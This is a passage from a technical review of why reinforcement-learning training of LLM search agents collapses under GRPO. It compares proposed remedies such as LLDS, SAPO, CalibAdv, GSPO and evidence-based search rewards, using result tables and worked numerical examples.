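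Suppose the log-likelihoods of a three-token query change by −0.3, +0.1 and −0.1. The total is −0.3, so the penalty applies, and it equals the sum of the two decreases, 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. If the changes were −0.1, +0.4 and −0.1, the total would be +0.2 and there would be no penalty. The software averages the penalty over all tokens and multiplies the result by a weight λ, usually 0.2.

The LLDS penalty can affect training only once the policy differs from the one that produced the rollouts. With the reported settings, each batch of 512 is split into two updates of 256. The two policies are identical before the first update, so the penalty is zero for that update and affects only the second.

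The table shows average exact match on the usual seven test sets.

| Model | GRPO | GRPO with LLDS |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B Base | 0.312 | 0.360 |
| Qwen2.5-3B Instruct | 0.336 | 0.441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Base | 0.350 | 0.480 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | 0.396 | 0.483 |

The 3B Base model still searched only once per question. A variant, LLDS-MA, puts less weight on protecting the final answer, which discourages the model from answering early. With this variant, the model searched more than twice per question and scored 0.440. Deng and colleagues report a relative gain of 45.2%, but the gain over the 0.312 in their table is 41%.

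All the GRPO scores come from the original Search-R1 paper, so the comparison mixes the effect of LLDS with any differences in the training set-up. Those scores are also from checkpoints saved before collapse, so the models being compared trained for different lengths of time. The evidence on stability is stronger. GRPO alone collapsed within 300 steps on all four models, and LLDS prevented collapse every time. In a test on the 3B Instruct model, training collapsed at about step 200 with no penalty and at about step 220 with λ = 0.01, but continued past step 500 with λ = 0.2.

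Protecting likelihood therefore prevents collapse, but this doesn't show that falling likelihood on correct rollouts originally caused it. LLDS also keeps the policy close to its previous version, and other restraints might have worked as well. It even applies to groups in which every rollout was wrong, because their advantages are all zero.

### SAPO: importance ratios that drift toward zero

In *Improving Search Agent with One Line of Code*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked the importance ratio ρ, which falls below 1 when a token becomes less likely than it was when the model generated it. In their GRPO run, the ratios stayed close to 1 at first and then dropped sharply. The share of clipped tokens jumped, and reward, which had been rising, fell. They call this importance sampling distribution drift and attribute it mainly to the suppression of tokens from correct rollouts.

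Clipping doesn't restore a token whose probability has already fallen. In a wrong rollout, it only stops the update from pushing the probability lower. In a correct rollout, the gradient pulls the probability back up, but that pull equals the advantage multiplied by the ratio, so it weakens as the probability falls. Suppose the token had a probability of 0.10 when the model wrote it and an advantage of +1.22. If the probability has since fallen to 0.05, the ratio is 0.5 and the pull is 0.61. If it has fallen to 0.001, the ratio is 0.01 and the pull is only 0.012.

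*Rewards as Labels* (2026) makes the same criticism of GRPO, but its measurements suggest that the updates usually lose little strength. About 5% of the tokens in correct rollouts had ratios between 1 − ε and 1, and the updates for those tokens kept about 98% of their strength.

Search Agent Policy Optimization (SAPO) adds the term γ log ρ to the objective for any token that comes from a rollout with a positive advantage and whose ratio ρ is below a threshold τ. With γ at 0.1, this adds a constant 0.1 to the upward pull on the token, however far its probability has fallen. In the example above, the pull rises from 0.61 to 0.71 at a probability of 0.05, and from 0.012 to 0.112 at 0.001.

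Li and colleagues present the penalty as a response to excessive shifts, but the best threshold they found was 1.0, at which any fall triggers it. Exact match late in training was 0.442 with that threshold, compared with 0.425 at 0.8 and 0.418 at 0.6. At 1.0, SAPO is almost the same as a version of LLDS that treats each token separately, although the two came from rather different explanations of collapse. The main difference between the methods is that SAPO ignores rollouts with an advantage of zero.

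SAPO raised the average exact match of a 3B model from 0.336 to 0.442, but the lower figure is again Search-R1's published score. SAPO also used a token F1 reward and allowed up to five searches. When Li and colleagues trained all versions in the same way for 300 steps, the results were as follows:

| Version | Average exact match |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.388 |
| Penalty on every token | 0.398 |
| Penalty only where the ratio has fallen | 0.417 |
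| Penalty only where it has fallen in a correct rollout (SAPO) | 0.429 |

The penalty therefore accounts for about 4 of the 10.6 points. Most of that gain appeared even when the penalty also covered tokens with falling probability in wrong rollouts, which weakens the claim that the suppression of correct rollouts is the main problem. The paper reports no repeated runs, so the remaining 1.2 points may be noise. SAPO also raised the average scores of two Llama models of similar size, from 0.305 to 0.366 and from 0.322 to 0.422.

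The theory behind SAPO has a gap as well. Li and colleagues define drift by multiplying together all the ratios in a rollout. If each of 500 tokens has a ratio of 0.99, the product is below 0.01, which looks like a disaster. But GRPO weights each token by its own ratio, so every update keeps 99% of its strength. Ratios also return to 1 with each new batch of rollouts. If their average falls over the course of training, each batch must be moving the policy further than before, and that may be a result of instability and not its cause. (A mismatch between the software that samples rollouts and the software that trains on them can also distort the ratios.)

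### CalibAdv: too much blame and too little praise

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword*, attribute collapse to negative advantages outweighing positive ones, as they did almost throughout training in their GRPO runs. They argue that the updates kept pushing the model away from fluent text that ended in a wrong answer, with too little reinforcement of good text to counteract this. The model's outputs degenerated into mixtures of letters and symbols, and later into endless repetition.

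GRPO's advantages sum to zero within each group, so it isn't obvious how penalties can outweigh rewards. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) gives the formulas for right-or-wrong rewards. With n⁺ correct rollouts and n⁻ wrong ones, each correct rollout gets an advantage of √(n⁻/n⁺) and each wrong one gets −√(n⁺/n⁻), so both sides total √(n⁺n⁻) in size. Any imbalance must therefore come from how the advantages are counted, for example by token or by turn when wrong rollouts contain more of them. If wrong rollouts are on average 50% longer and every token counts equally, the penalties outweigh the rewards by 1.5 to 1.

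CalibAdv, the method Wu and colleagues propose, makes three changes:

- **Softer blame for helpful searches.** The documents retrieved by the group's best rollouts, if their token F1 is at least 0.7, count as "silver" documents. A search in a failed rollout then gets a score c, the share of its documents that are silver, and its negative advantage shrinks by a factor of 1 − c. If two of its three documents are silver, an advantage of −0.82 becomes −0.27. Searches that largely repeat an earlier one get no relief.
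- **Rebalanced final answers.** In the last turn, the software scales up the positive advantages in each group until their total matches that of the negative ones.
- **A fixed opening tag.** Every turn starts with the same tag, which marks the beginning of the model's reasoning. CalibAdv puts it in the prompt, so that the model no longer writes it or trains on it.

The strictest version of the document test requires all of a search's documents to be silver. By that test, 44% of a 7B agent's penalised searches were probably good. This is in line with Liu and colleagues' finding that 38% to 51% of the search text in failed rollouts was useful.

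To test the document score, Wu and colleagues had another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, judge 100 searches at each level of the score. It rated 17% of searches as helpful when none of their documents were silver, 39% when one in three was, 59% when two in three were, and 83% when all were. The researchers also checked 100 searches at the top level themselves and found 89% helpful. The score is only a proxy, since a pointless search in a correct rollout also adds its documents to the silver set. It also doesn't help when no rollout in a group scores well enough, as happened in 25% to 30% of groups for most of training. But replacing it with DeepSeek-V3.2's ratings during training barely changed the result (56.74 against 56.70) and took 67% longer.

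The next table shows the effect of adding the three changes one at a time to a 7B agent. The last column gives the share of outputs to which the model assigned such a low probability that they were nearly always nonsense.

| Version | Average token F1 | Nonsensical outputs |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 49.15 | training collapsed |
| Fixed opening tag | 52.63 | 7.37% |
| Tag and softer blame | 56.25 | 6.66% |
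| Tag, softer blame and rebalanced answers | 56.70 | 0.00% |

Moving a single tag into the prompt let the agent finish its 205 training steps, whereas ordinary GRPO had collapsed at step 58. The tag is an extreme case of text that right and wrong rollouts share, and its tokens made up almost all of those affected by clipping. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Turn-Level Importance Sampling* (2025) similarly reports that most of the clipped tokens in another search agent were format symbols such as angle brackets. Once the format broke, that agent's searches stopped working and training collapsed.

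Reducing the penalties on searches that retrieved silver documents brought the largest remaining gain in accuracy, but much of that gain may come from weaker penalties in general. The agent still scored 55.1 when Wu and colleagues halved the penalties on all searches, whether or not they retrieved silver documents. Rebalancing added little accuracy but stopped the agent from producing nonsense.

### Do these accounts show a cause?

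| Account | What it measures | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Likelihood of correct rollouts, over one update or the whole run | Strength of the brake on falling likelihood |
| Li and colleagues | Token probabilities relative to the policy that sampled them | Which tokens get the penalty, and at what threshold |
| Wu and colleagues | Total negative against total positive advantage | Size of the positive advantages in the final turn |

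In each case the training curves show only that something changed before or during collapse. The interventions are better evidence. Wu and colleagues removed the other two parts of CalibAdv and varied only the rebalancing on a 3B model. Weaker positive advantages led to garbled text and collapse, while stronger ones kept training stable but lowered the reward the model could reach. The balance clearly matters, but strengthening the positive advantages also raises the likelihood of correct rollouts, so this result fits Deng and colleagues' explanation equally well.

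Two experiments outside search bear on the claim about ratios. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, trained a 3B model on Countdown, a puzzle in which one combines given numbers to reach a target. In the first experiment, they fixed the ratio's weight in the update at 1 but kept the clipping, so that tokens whose probability had fallen got their full upward pull. Training was about as stable as with ordinary GRPO, but ordinary GRPO didn't collapse in that test, so the result doesn't show whether the change can prevent collapse. In the second, more telling experiment, they made only one update per batch, which keeps the ratio at exactly 1 and would have left LLDS and SAPO with nothing to act on. GRPO still collapsed within 800 steps, so drifting ratios are not necessary for collapse, at least on this task.

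Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, came closer to locating the harmful updates. They trained on mathematics, reusing each batch for 1,024 updates with very loose clipping. Before collapse, the ratios fell sharply on tokens from wrong rollouts. Removing the tokens with tiny ratios from the update didn't help, but removing the tokens that came after them did. The problem began at the tokens with tiny ratios, but the harmful updates came from the text that followed. Search agents normally reuse their rollouts far less, so the cause may differ, but the same method of removing tokens would still apply.

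To separate the three accounts, one could start several runs from the same checkpoint at around step 100, before likelihood drops sharply, and change one thing in each:

- Remove the penalty from first searches in wrong rollouts that retrieved the same documents as a correct rollout, and in a comparison run remove an equal amount of penalty from random tokens. If Deng and colleagues are right about shared openings, the targeted change should work much better.
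- Fix the ratio's weight at 1 for tokens in correct rollouts and leave everything else alone. If vanishing ratios are the cause, this should prevent collapse.
- Shrink all penalties equally until they match the positive advantages. If the overall balance is what matters, this should be enough, even though good first searches still get some blame.

Each run would need several random seeds and a record of all three measurements. Nobody has published such a comparison for search agents.

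### Does protecting likelihood limit exploration?

Wu and colleagues object that LLDS may keep an agent from trying new things. They trained it alongside their own method with the same data and search engine, and report average token F1:

| Model | GRPO | LLDS | CalibAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.15 | 54.70 | 56.70 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.75 | 49.52 | 51.34 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.64 | no usable model | 52.26 |

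GRPO collapsed on all three models, and LLDS prevented this on two of them. The third, Qwen2.5-3B, never learned properly with LLDS. Wu and colleagues suggest that the penalty restricted exploration and trapped the model in a poor strategy, but they don't test this explanation, and the result comes from their own run of a rival method.

There is a plausible reason for it, however. Probabilities have to sum to 1, so a better query can become more likely only if other text becomes less likely. If a clumsy query also led to a correct answer, LLDS resists lowering that query's probability. It also resists such decreases on questions where every rollout failed, which are the ones where the agent most needs to try something else.

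Deng and colleagues trained a model of the same size successfully, so the failure isn't inevitable. They argue that LLDS interferes little because it acts only on actions whose overall likelihood has fallen. But their 3B Base model kept searching only once per question until they relaxed the protection of its answers. A 3B Llama model did the same, and improved from 0.374 to 0.427 with the relaxed version. Both cases suggest that LLDS can preserve a bad habit, and that a more selective penalty can weaken it.

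SAPO's results also favour a selective penalty, since the narrowest version scored 3.1 points higher than the one covering every token. Li and colleagues say the narrow version leaves more room to explore, but they measured accuracy, not exploration. A direct test would count the different queries and documents in each group of rollouts, with and without the penalty, before either run begins to collapse.

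## Which training choices cause or prevent collapse?

Engineers can detect a collapse only from the metrics that the training software logs. Two studies of other kinds of agent add to the evidence from search agents about these metrics. *ARLArena* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared training methods on household tasks, online shopping, a puzzle and mathematics. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) measured whether an agent's reasoning still depends on the task it is given.

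| Measurement | What happened | When |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of correct rollouts (Deng and colleagues) | Fell slowly from about step 60 | Well before reward fell |
| Link between reasoning and task (*RAGEN-2*) | Weakened | Before the success rate fell |
| Share of rollouts with an answer (Xu and colleagues) | Dropped sharply | Together with reward |
| Tokens outside the clipping range (*ARLArena*) | Multiplied, mostly in failed attempts | During the collapse |
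| Share of actions in a valid format (*ARLArena*) | Dropped sharply | During the collapse |
| Gradient size (Deng and colleagues) | Exploded | After reward had begun to fall |

An exploding gradient, the most familiar warning sign, can therefore appear so late that the engineer can only go back to an earlier checkpoint. Entropy and response length are hard to interpret. Entropy rose sharply when Deng and colleagues' search agents collapsed, but it stayed high in *RAGEN-2* while the reasoning got worse. In the CANOPY experiments, very low entropy accompanied poor results. Response length barely changed in Deng and colleagues' runs, surged in a run described below, and shrank in all eight runs plotted in *RAGEN-2*, including one that used the paper's own remedy.

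### PPO, GRPO and REINFORCE

In the original Search-R1 experiments, GRPO's reward eventually collapsed and PPO's didn't, but GRPO learned faster at first on every model, because PPO's critic needs some training before its predictions are useful. The test scores that Jin and colleagues report don't reflect this difference in stability. GRPO scored about one point higher on three of the four models, and PPO was clearly better only on the 7B Base model, by 0.431 to 0.350, so the general reason to choose PPO is its stability.

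*How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* adds a third method, REINFORCE (1992). In its plainest form, it weights each token in a rollout by the rollout's reward, without a critic or a comparison within a group. Xu and colleagues trained agents with all three methods for 600 steps, using exact match as the reward. GRPO often collapsed, while PPO and REINFORCE converged.

| Method | 7B, published average | 7B, mean of the seven test sets | 3B, mean of the seven test sets |
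|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 0.437 | 0.425 | 0.328 |
| GRPO | 0.433 | 0.422 | 0.320 |
| PPO | 0.422 | 0.422 | 0.297 |

At 7B, the average accuracies of PPO, REINFORCE and GRPO are within about 0.3 points of each other when all three are calculated with the same formula. PPO looks clearly the least accurate in the published averages because those for REINFORCE and GRPO give equal weight to the single-fact and multi-hop groups, while the one for PPO gives equal weight to each dataset. At 3B, REINFORCE leads PPO by 3.1 points. However, REINFORCE and GRPO sampled five rollouts per question and PPO sampled one, so PPO may have had less data to learn from.

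The 7B agents differed more in how they searched. The PPO agent averaged about two searches for both single-fact questions (1.96) and multi-hop questions (1.98). The REINFORCE agent averaged 1.02 and 1.68, respectively, so it made extra searches mainly where they were likely to help. Xu and colleagues attribute this difference to PPO's critic, which may fail to identify redundant searches. At 3B, the difference disappeared because every agent searched exactly once.

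It is less clear why REINFORCE was stable. The paper's main text attributes its stability to the absence of a baseline, but the appendix describes using the five rollouts to estimate one. Without a baseline, a wrong answer has a weight of zero, so REINFORCE would never penalise a good search that ended in failure. If it did use a baseline, it would penalise failed rollouts much as GRPO does, and the stability would need another explanation.

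### Runaway thinking

PPO can collapse too, as it did in Xu and colleagues' experiments when they used Search-R1's prompt, which tells the model to reason inside thinking tags every time it gets new information. They compared this "slow thinking" prompt with a "fast thinking" one that lets the model search or answer directly.

Early in training, the slow-thinking agent reasoned sensibly. Later, when asked what year the Jacksonville Jaguars last made the playoffs, it wrote several thinking blocks, some only a few words long and one empty, but still answered correctly. After the collapse, it retrieved a passage about the first Curious George book and then wrote "1941" in one thinking block after another, despite the software's message that its action was invalid.

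Before this collapse, rollouts with more thinking blocks tended to earn higher rewards, with a correlation of 0.43, compared with −0.05 in a stable run. Xu and colleagues suggest that PPO credited the extra blocks for success they hadn't caused and reinforced them, which produced still more blocks. The correlation can't establish this, but it is what one would expect if everything in a successful rollout gets credit.

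The fast prompt kept training stable at both model sizes and raised average exact match from 0.403 to 0.422 at 7B and from 0.289 to 0.297 at 3B. The accuracy gain is less certain than the stability gain, because Jin and colleagues had reported 0.431 at 7B with the slow prompt, which Xu and colleagues couldn't reproduce. Jin and colleagues also didn't see PPO collapse with that prompt. Xu and colleagues got their best agents, which scored 0.442 at 7B and 0.331 at 3B, by combining the fast prompt, REINFORCE and token F1 with penalties for not searching or not answering.

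### Empty and malformed turns

Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleTIR*, traced how the text that a tool returns can wreck training in an agent that solves mathematics problems by writing and running Python. They didn't test search, but a search agent goes through the same loop:

1. After reading unfamiliar text from the tool, the model picks more tokens that it considers unlikely.
2. Those tokens join the context for the next turn and make it stranger still.
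3. The model eventually writes a "void turn", which contains neither a complete block of code nor a final answer. It may be half-finished code, repetition, or a response that stops too soon.

Unlikely tokens are a problem because they produce large gradients. For a token that clipping doesn't remove, the gradient with respect to the model's output scores has a size proportional to

ρ · |A| · √(1 − 2P + Σ Pⱼ²)

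where ρ is the importance ratio, A is the advantage, P is the probability of the token the model wrote, and the sum runs over every token it could have written. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. The square root is 0.14 if it writes the likely token and 1.27 if it writes the unlikely one, which is nine times as large.

The ratio ρ, a token's current probability divided by its probability when it was generated, can enlarge the gradient further. PPO's clipping puts no upper limit on ρ when the advantage is negative. If a token in a failed rollout had a probability of 0.0001 when it was generated and has 0.001 now, ρ is 10 and the gradient is ten times as large as it would be at a ratio of 1.

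When updating the model, SimpleTIR leaves out every rollout that contains a void turn. Xue and colleagues compared it with narrower remedies on a 7B model. The table shows each version's best score within 1,000 updates on two sets of mathematics problems.

| Version | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary multi-turn training | 20.8 | 73.1 |
| Leave out the least likely tokens | 23.3 | 72.8 |
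| Leave out tokens with the highest ratios | 26.3 | 75.0 |
| End the rollout at a void turn, but train on it | 26.1 | 77.3 |
| Leave out every rollout with a void turn | 50.5 | 88.4 |

Ending the rollout early helped only a little, so most of the damage came from training on these rollouts, not from what the model wrote after the void turn. Rollouts with void turns nearly always fail, and GRPO would penalise their sensible opening turns along with the nonsense. The filter prevents that penalty and also removes large gradients, but the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

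In a search agent, a void turn would be one with neither a query nor an answer. Xue and colleagues warn that void turns may be a less useful marker outside their setting. Dropping rollouts that contain void turns also conflicts with the penalties that stopped answer avoidance. Subtracting 0.1 for a missing answer teaches the agent to answer, while dropping the rollout teaches it nothing about that failure. Neither paper compares the two approaches.

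Malformed tool calls can prevent a search agent from learning at all, so a sensible format is one the model can already write. In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) tried three ways of getting Qwen2.5-7B Base to write its searches in JSON, a structured data format. The model couldn't do so reliably, and training failed completely. With simple Search-R1 tags, the same model reached an average exact match of 45.5%. Qwen3-8B, which had learned JSON tool calls beforehand, did better with JSON (49.5%) than with the simple tags (42.4%).

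### Stale rollouts and mismatched software

When engineers split a batch of rollouts into several updates, the later updates use stale rollouts, which an older policy produced.

In *ARLArena*, Wang and colleagues varied the number of updates per batch. They collected rollouts for 128, 512 or 1,024 mathematics problems at a time and kept the update size at 128, which gave one, four or eight updates per batch. First-try accuracy on the AIME contest fell from 27.0% to 24.2% and then 19.5%. In a similar test on household tasks, the success rate fell from 60.8% to 58.4% and then 52.7%. Performance declined gradually in both tests and did not collapse. The CANOPY experiments also found that more updates per batch hurt performance, and adding a second update was one of the most harmful changes they tested. The obvious fix is to make fewer updates per batch, but a search agent then has to run more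 searches for the same number of updates.

Even a fresh rollout can come from a slightly different policy than the one being trained. Most training set-ups use one program to generate text quickly and another to compute the updates. Both use the same weights, but they round numbers and order calculations differently, so their token probabilities don't match exactly. If the sampling program gives a token a probability of 0.002 and the training program gives it 0.001, the token appears twice as often as it would under the training program's probabilities. The usual importance ratio doesn't correct for this, because it compares two probabilities from the training program and so starts at exactly 1.

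One correction weights each token by the training program's probability divided by the sampling program's, with a cap to stop a few tokens from dominating. *RAGEN-2* cites work that proposes two other fixes, using the FP16 number format and changing the learning-rate schedule. Xu and colleagues generated rollouts with vLLM, a fast sampling program, and trained with separate software, so their agents were exposed to this mismatch. They don't report its size. How much the mismatch contributes to collapse in search agents is an open question. The mismatch is one possible reason GRPO collapsed on the Countdown puzzle even with a single update per batch.

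### How much each token counts

A training program also has to decide how to average the loss over rollouts of different lengths. It can average over the tokens of each rollout and then over rollouts, or it can average over all the tokens at once:

- by rollout: (1/N) Σᵢ (1/Tᵢ) Σₜ ℓᵢₜ
- by token: (1/ΣᵢTᵢ) Σᵢ Σₜ ℓᵢₜ

The training loss can be averaged by rollout, which gives every rollout equal weight, or by token, which gives every token equal weight. With one rollout of 100 tokens and another of 400, averaging by rollout gives each token a weight of 1/200 in the short one and 1/800 in the long one, while averaging by token gives every token 1/500. Averaging by rollout therefore weakens both the reward for each token of a long, successful search and the penalty for each token of a long, rambling failure. The GRPO objective printed in Jin and colleagues' Search-R1 paper averages by rollout.

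*ARLArena* splits each rollout into turns and compares averaging by turn with averaging by token. Averaging by turn gave a lower score on the AIME mathematics test (27.6 versus 50.0) but a higher success rate on household tasks (72.6% versus 62.4%). Wang and colleagues attribute the lower mathematics score to the wide range of response lengths. Search rollouts also vary in length, which is a reason to average by token but doesn't prove that doing so prevents collapse.

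### One ratio per token or one per sequence?

GRPO clips each token separately, although the reward applies to the whole text. Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) uses a single ratio for the whole sequence:

s = (probability of the sequence now / its probability when sampled)^(1/T)

This is the geometric mean of the T token ratios. The exponent 1/T keeps long sequences from having extreme values.

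Suppose a sequence has 100 tokens, and every token's ratio has fallen to 0.97. Ordinary clipping at 0.8 and 1.2 has no effect, even though the probability of the whole sequence has fallen to about 5% of what it was (0.97¹⁰⁰). GSPO averages the token ratios, which gives 0.97 for the sequence. Because averaging keeps the ratio close to 1, GSPO needs much tighter limits, such as 0.997 and 1.004 for the household tasks in *ARLArena*. A ratio of 0.97 is below that range, so if the sequence has a negative advantage, GSPO stops lowering its probability.

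Wang and colleagues compared GSPO with other changes to GRPO. To give GRPO a stable starting point, they first trained a 4B model to imitate successful attempts, then penalised badly formatted output and added a KL penalty where needed. These steps alone raised GRPO's success on household tasks by 20.7, 7.3 and 18.1 points. The table shows the trained agents' success rates in ALFWorld (household tasks described in text), WebShop (a simulated online shop) and Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle).

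| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 62.4% | 57.7% | 83.9% |
| Soft clipping | 25.2% | 52.1% | 30.3% |
| Clipped weights that never block a token's gradient (CISPO) | 54.4% | 54.7% | 26.0% |
| One ratio per sequence (GSPO) | 78.6% | 72.5% | 82.2% |
| Extra credit for individual steps (GiGPO) | 81.1% | 56.6% | 82.7% |
| GRPO with dynamic sampling | 49.6% | 46.2% | 82.4% |
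| GSPO, step credit and dynamic sampling together (SAMPO) | 92.7% | 77.7% | 88.9% |

Soft clipping and CISPO both let tokens influence the update even when ordinary clipping would exclude them. (The soft-clipping method is also called SAPO but is unrelated to Search Agent Policy Optimization.) On ALFWorld, agents trained with either method learned quickly at first, then collapsed at around step 130. In the soft-clipping run, most of the tokens outside the clipping range came from failed attempts and had already become much less likely.

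To test whether these tokens were responsible, Wang and colleagues removed sequences that had both a negative advantage and a low ratio. Success rose from 25.2% to 76.9% with soft clipping and from 54.4% to 78.9% with CISPO. A stronger KL penalty raised soft clipping only to 48.1% and made CISPO worse. This is good evidence that training can collapse when it keeps penalising text the model has already become unlikely to write. It is weaker evidence about why ordinary GRPO collapses, because ordinary clipping already blocks much of that penalty.

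Dynamic sampling hurt GRPO for a different reason. Early in training, many groups contain only failures, but some of those failures are badly formatted and earn a lower reward than the rest. The model can learn the correct format from that difference, but dynamic sampling discards these groups because it filters only on success. The same could happen in search training that penalizes missing answers, unless the filter compares full rewards.

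GSPO also outperformed GRPO with an 8B model, by 79.7% to 50.9% on ALFWorld and 83.2% to 74.0% on WebShop. But its clipping limits need careful tuning. Tightening them from about 0.01 to 0.001 gained 3.4 points on ALFWorld, while tightening them to 0.0001 lost 9.9 points. None of the environments involved answering questions from retrieved passages, and the agent uses WebShop's search box to find products. GSPO's value for search agents is therefore still inferred from related tasks.

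### Reasoning that ignores the question

An agent can also get worse without writing nonsense. *RAGEN-2* uses the term "template collapse" for reasoning that is fluent and varied but barely depends on the task. For example, a search agent might find a dozen ways to write "I should look for more information about this topic" without mentioning the perfume or singer it was asked about.

Entropy misses this because it measures variety among responses to the same input. If X is the input and Z is the reasoning, the total variety splits into two parts:

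H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

H(Z | X) measures how much the reasoning varies for a given input, and entropy monitors track this quantity. I(X; Z), the mutual information, measures how much the reasoning reveals about the input that produced it. In template collapse, H(Z | X) stays high while I(X; Z) falls.

To estimate mutual information, the researchers take a piece of reasoning and calculate how likely the model would be to write it after each input in the batch. They then measure how often the true input gives the highest likelihood. With 64 inputs, template reasoning that ignores the input would match the true one only 1.6% of the time, by chance. The match rate fell before the agents' success rate did. The check uses the policy itself to calculate the likelihoods, so it needs no second model.

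The proposed cause is groups with nearly equal rewards, where the KL penalty and any entropy bonus outweigh the weak reward signal. Those terms don't depend on whether the reasoning suits the task, so over many updates they can make the reasoning less specific to it. The remedy ranks groups by reward variance and keeps the top ones that together account for 90% of the total variance. Unlike dynamic sampling, it can also drop groups whose rewards differ only slightly.

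With PPO and a 3B model, this filter raised the success rate from 12.9% to 28.9% on Sokoban and from 67.0% to 77.9% on FrozenLake, a navigation game. It made almost no difference on two kinds of mathematics problem, where the model already succeeded more than 90% of the time. With GRPO, it lowered the FrozenLake score by 3.0 points. In a more direct test of the cause, agents trained only on the quarter of Sokoban groups with the most variance reached 21.1%, compared with 11.0% for those trained on the quarter with the least.

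Mutual information is a better warning sign than entropy in these experiments, but it is not reliable. Its best version correlated with success at 0.39, while the entropy measures correlated at between −0.11 and −0.14. In one comparison, a different filter raised Sokoban success from 12.9% to 16.8% even though the mutual-information score dropped from 0.83 to 0.20.

Wang and colleagues list a Search-R1 task among their seven environments, but their main comparison covers only Sokoban, FrozenLake and the two kinds of mathematics problem. The measure may also be too easy to satisfy in search. An agent that copies every question into the search box would produce text that is easy to match to its question, even if it had stopped reasoning about what to look for.

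## Can a search be rewarded for the evidence it finds?

Training can also reward a search directly for retrieving something the answer needs, without waiting for the final answer. On the perfume question, the query that found Britney Spears and the one that found her birthplace would both earn credit, even if the agent then answered "Jackson, Mississippi". Grounded Credit Assignment is a mild version of this idea, since it adjusts the outcome credit by at most 10%. Going further requires deciding what counts as evidence and where the credit enters the update.

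Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) made an early attempt in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*. They added 0.1 to the reward when a rollout gave a wrong answer in the right format but had retrieved a passage containing the reference answer. Across two model sizes and two algorithms, average exact match fell in three of the four cases, by up to 4.9 points, and rose by 0.3 points in the other. Larger bonuses did more harm. They concluded that the outcome reward already teaches the agent to write good queries.

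However, their bonus applied to the whole rollout, including the wrong answer at the end. If all five rollouts in a group fail and only one of them retrieved the answer, GRPO gives every token in that rollout an advantage of +2.00, no matter how small the bonus is.

### Stopping the credit where the answer appears

Ma and colleagues avoid this in TSPO by giving each turn its own reward. If the final answer is correct, every turn gets 1. If it is wrong, each turn up to and including the first one that retrieved the reference answer gets a partial reward α, and the rest get 0. TSPO then compares each turn with the same-numbered turn in the group's other rollouts. With α set to 1, three four-turn rollouts would score as follows:

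| Rollout | Reward, turns 1–2 | Reward, turns 3–4 | Advantage, turns 1–2 | Advantage, turns 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | 1 | +0.71 | +1.41 |
| Retrieves the answer on turn 2, then answers wrongly | 1 | 0 | +0.71 | −0.71 |
| Never retrieves the answer | 0 | 0 | −1.41 | −0.71 |

The second rollout now gets credit for its searches and blame for what followed. But in the version that scored highest, Ma and colleagues use these rewards only when every rollout in the group fails. The turns after the discovery then have a reward of 0 in every rollout, so misreading a passage gets neither credit nor blame. The value of α hardly matters because the normalisation cancels it out, and values of 0.5 and 1 gave similar results.

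Agents often retrieve the reference answer but are still marked wrong. In 51,713 test rollouts from a 7B agent, the search results contained the reference answer 35,737 times, but the agent answered correctly in 10,092 rollouts. Some of the others used their evidence correctly but were marked wrong because of wording. For example, when asked who won the first Nobel Prize in Physics, one agent answered "Wilhelm Röntgen", which exact match rejected because the reference was "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen".

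None of the 51,713 rollouts gave a correct answer without retrieving it, and Ma and colleagues treat retrieval as necessary for success. Retrieval can't be necessary in general, because the 3B Search-R1 agent in the grounding study had no retrieved evidence for 23% of its correct answers. TSPO also rewards every turn before the agent retrieves the answer, whether or not the turn was useful, but gives nothing for a search that identifies Spears if the agent never finds her birthplace.

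### Scoring each piece of evidence

A search can be credited for finding intermediate facts only if those facts are known. Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, built 14,000 training questions with known intermediate facts. They started from pairs of people, places or things that appear together in a Wikipedia sentence and that Wikidata connects by a relation. They then chained and combined these relations into questions of one to four hops. A language model described the starting point without naming it, and templates supplied the rest of the wording. Each question therefore comes with its subquestions, the passages that answer them, and a record of which subquestions depend on which.

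They compared three ways to score what an agent has retrieved so far:

- **Coverage** is the share of subquestions for which the agent has retrieved all the supporting passages.
- **Coverage with prerequisites** counts a subquestion only if the agent also has the evidence for everything it depends on.
- **Answer match** is 1 once any retrieved document contains the final answer, and 0 until then.

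One question asks for the dynasty of the father of Burma's monarch from 1171 to 1174. Answering it takes a chain of three facts, A → B → C, where A identifies the monarch, B his father and C the father's dynasty. In one rollout, the first search returned the passages for A and C, but nothing showing that the man in C was the monarch's father. Coverage was then 2/3, but only 1/3 with prerequisites, because C doesn't count until B is found. If a later search finds B, coverage rises by 1/3, while coverage with prerequisites rises by 2/3 because C now counts as well. Each search earns whatever it adds to the previous best score, so repeating a successful search earns nothing.

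Huang and colleagues also tried two places to put the credit. For whole-rollout credit, they add a quarter of the final evidence score to the outcome reward, which is token F1, and GRPO spreads the result over every token. For local credit, they leave the outcome advantage alone and add a term to the tokens of the query:

A(query) = A(outcome) + 0.5 · ℓ · L/Q

Here ℓ measures how much new evidence the search found compared with the search at the same position in the other rollouts, standardised like a GRPO reward. L is the length of the full tool call and Q is the length of the query inside it, so L/Q is at least 1.

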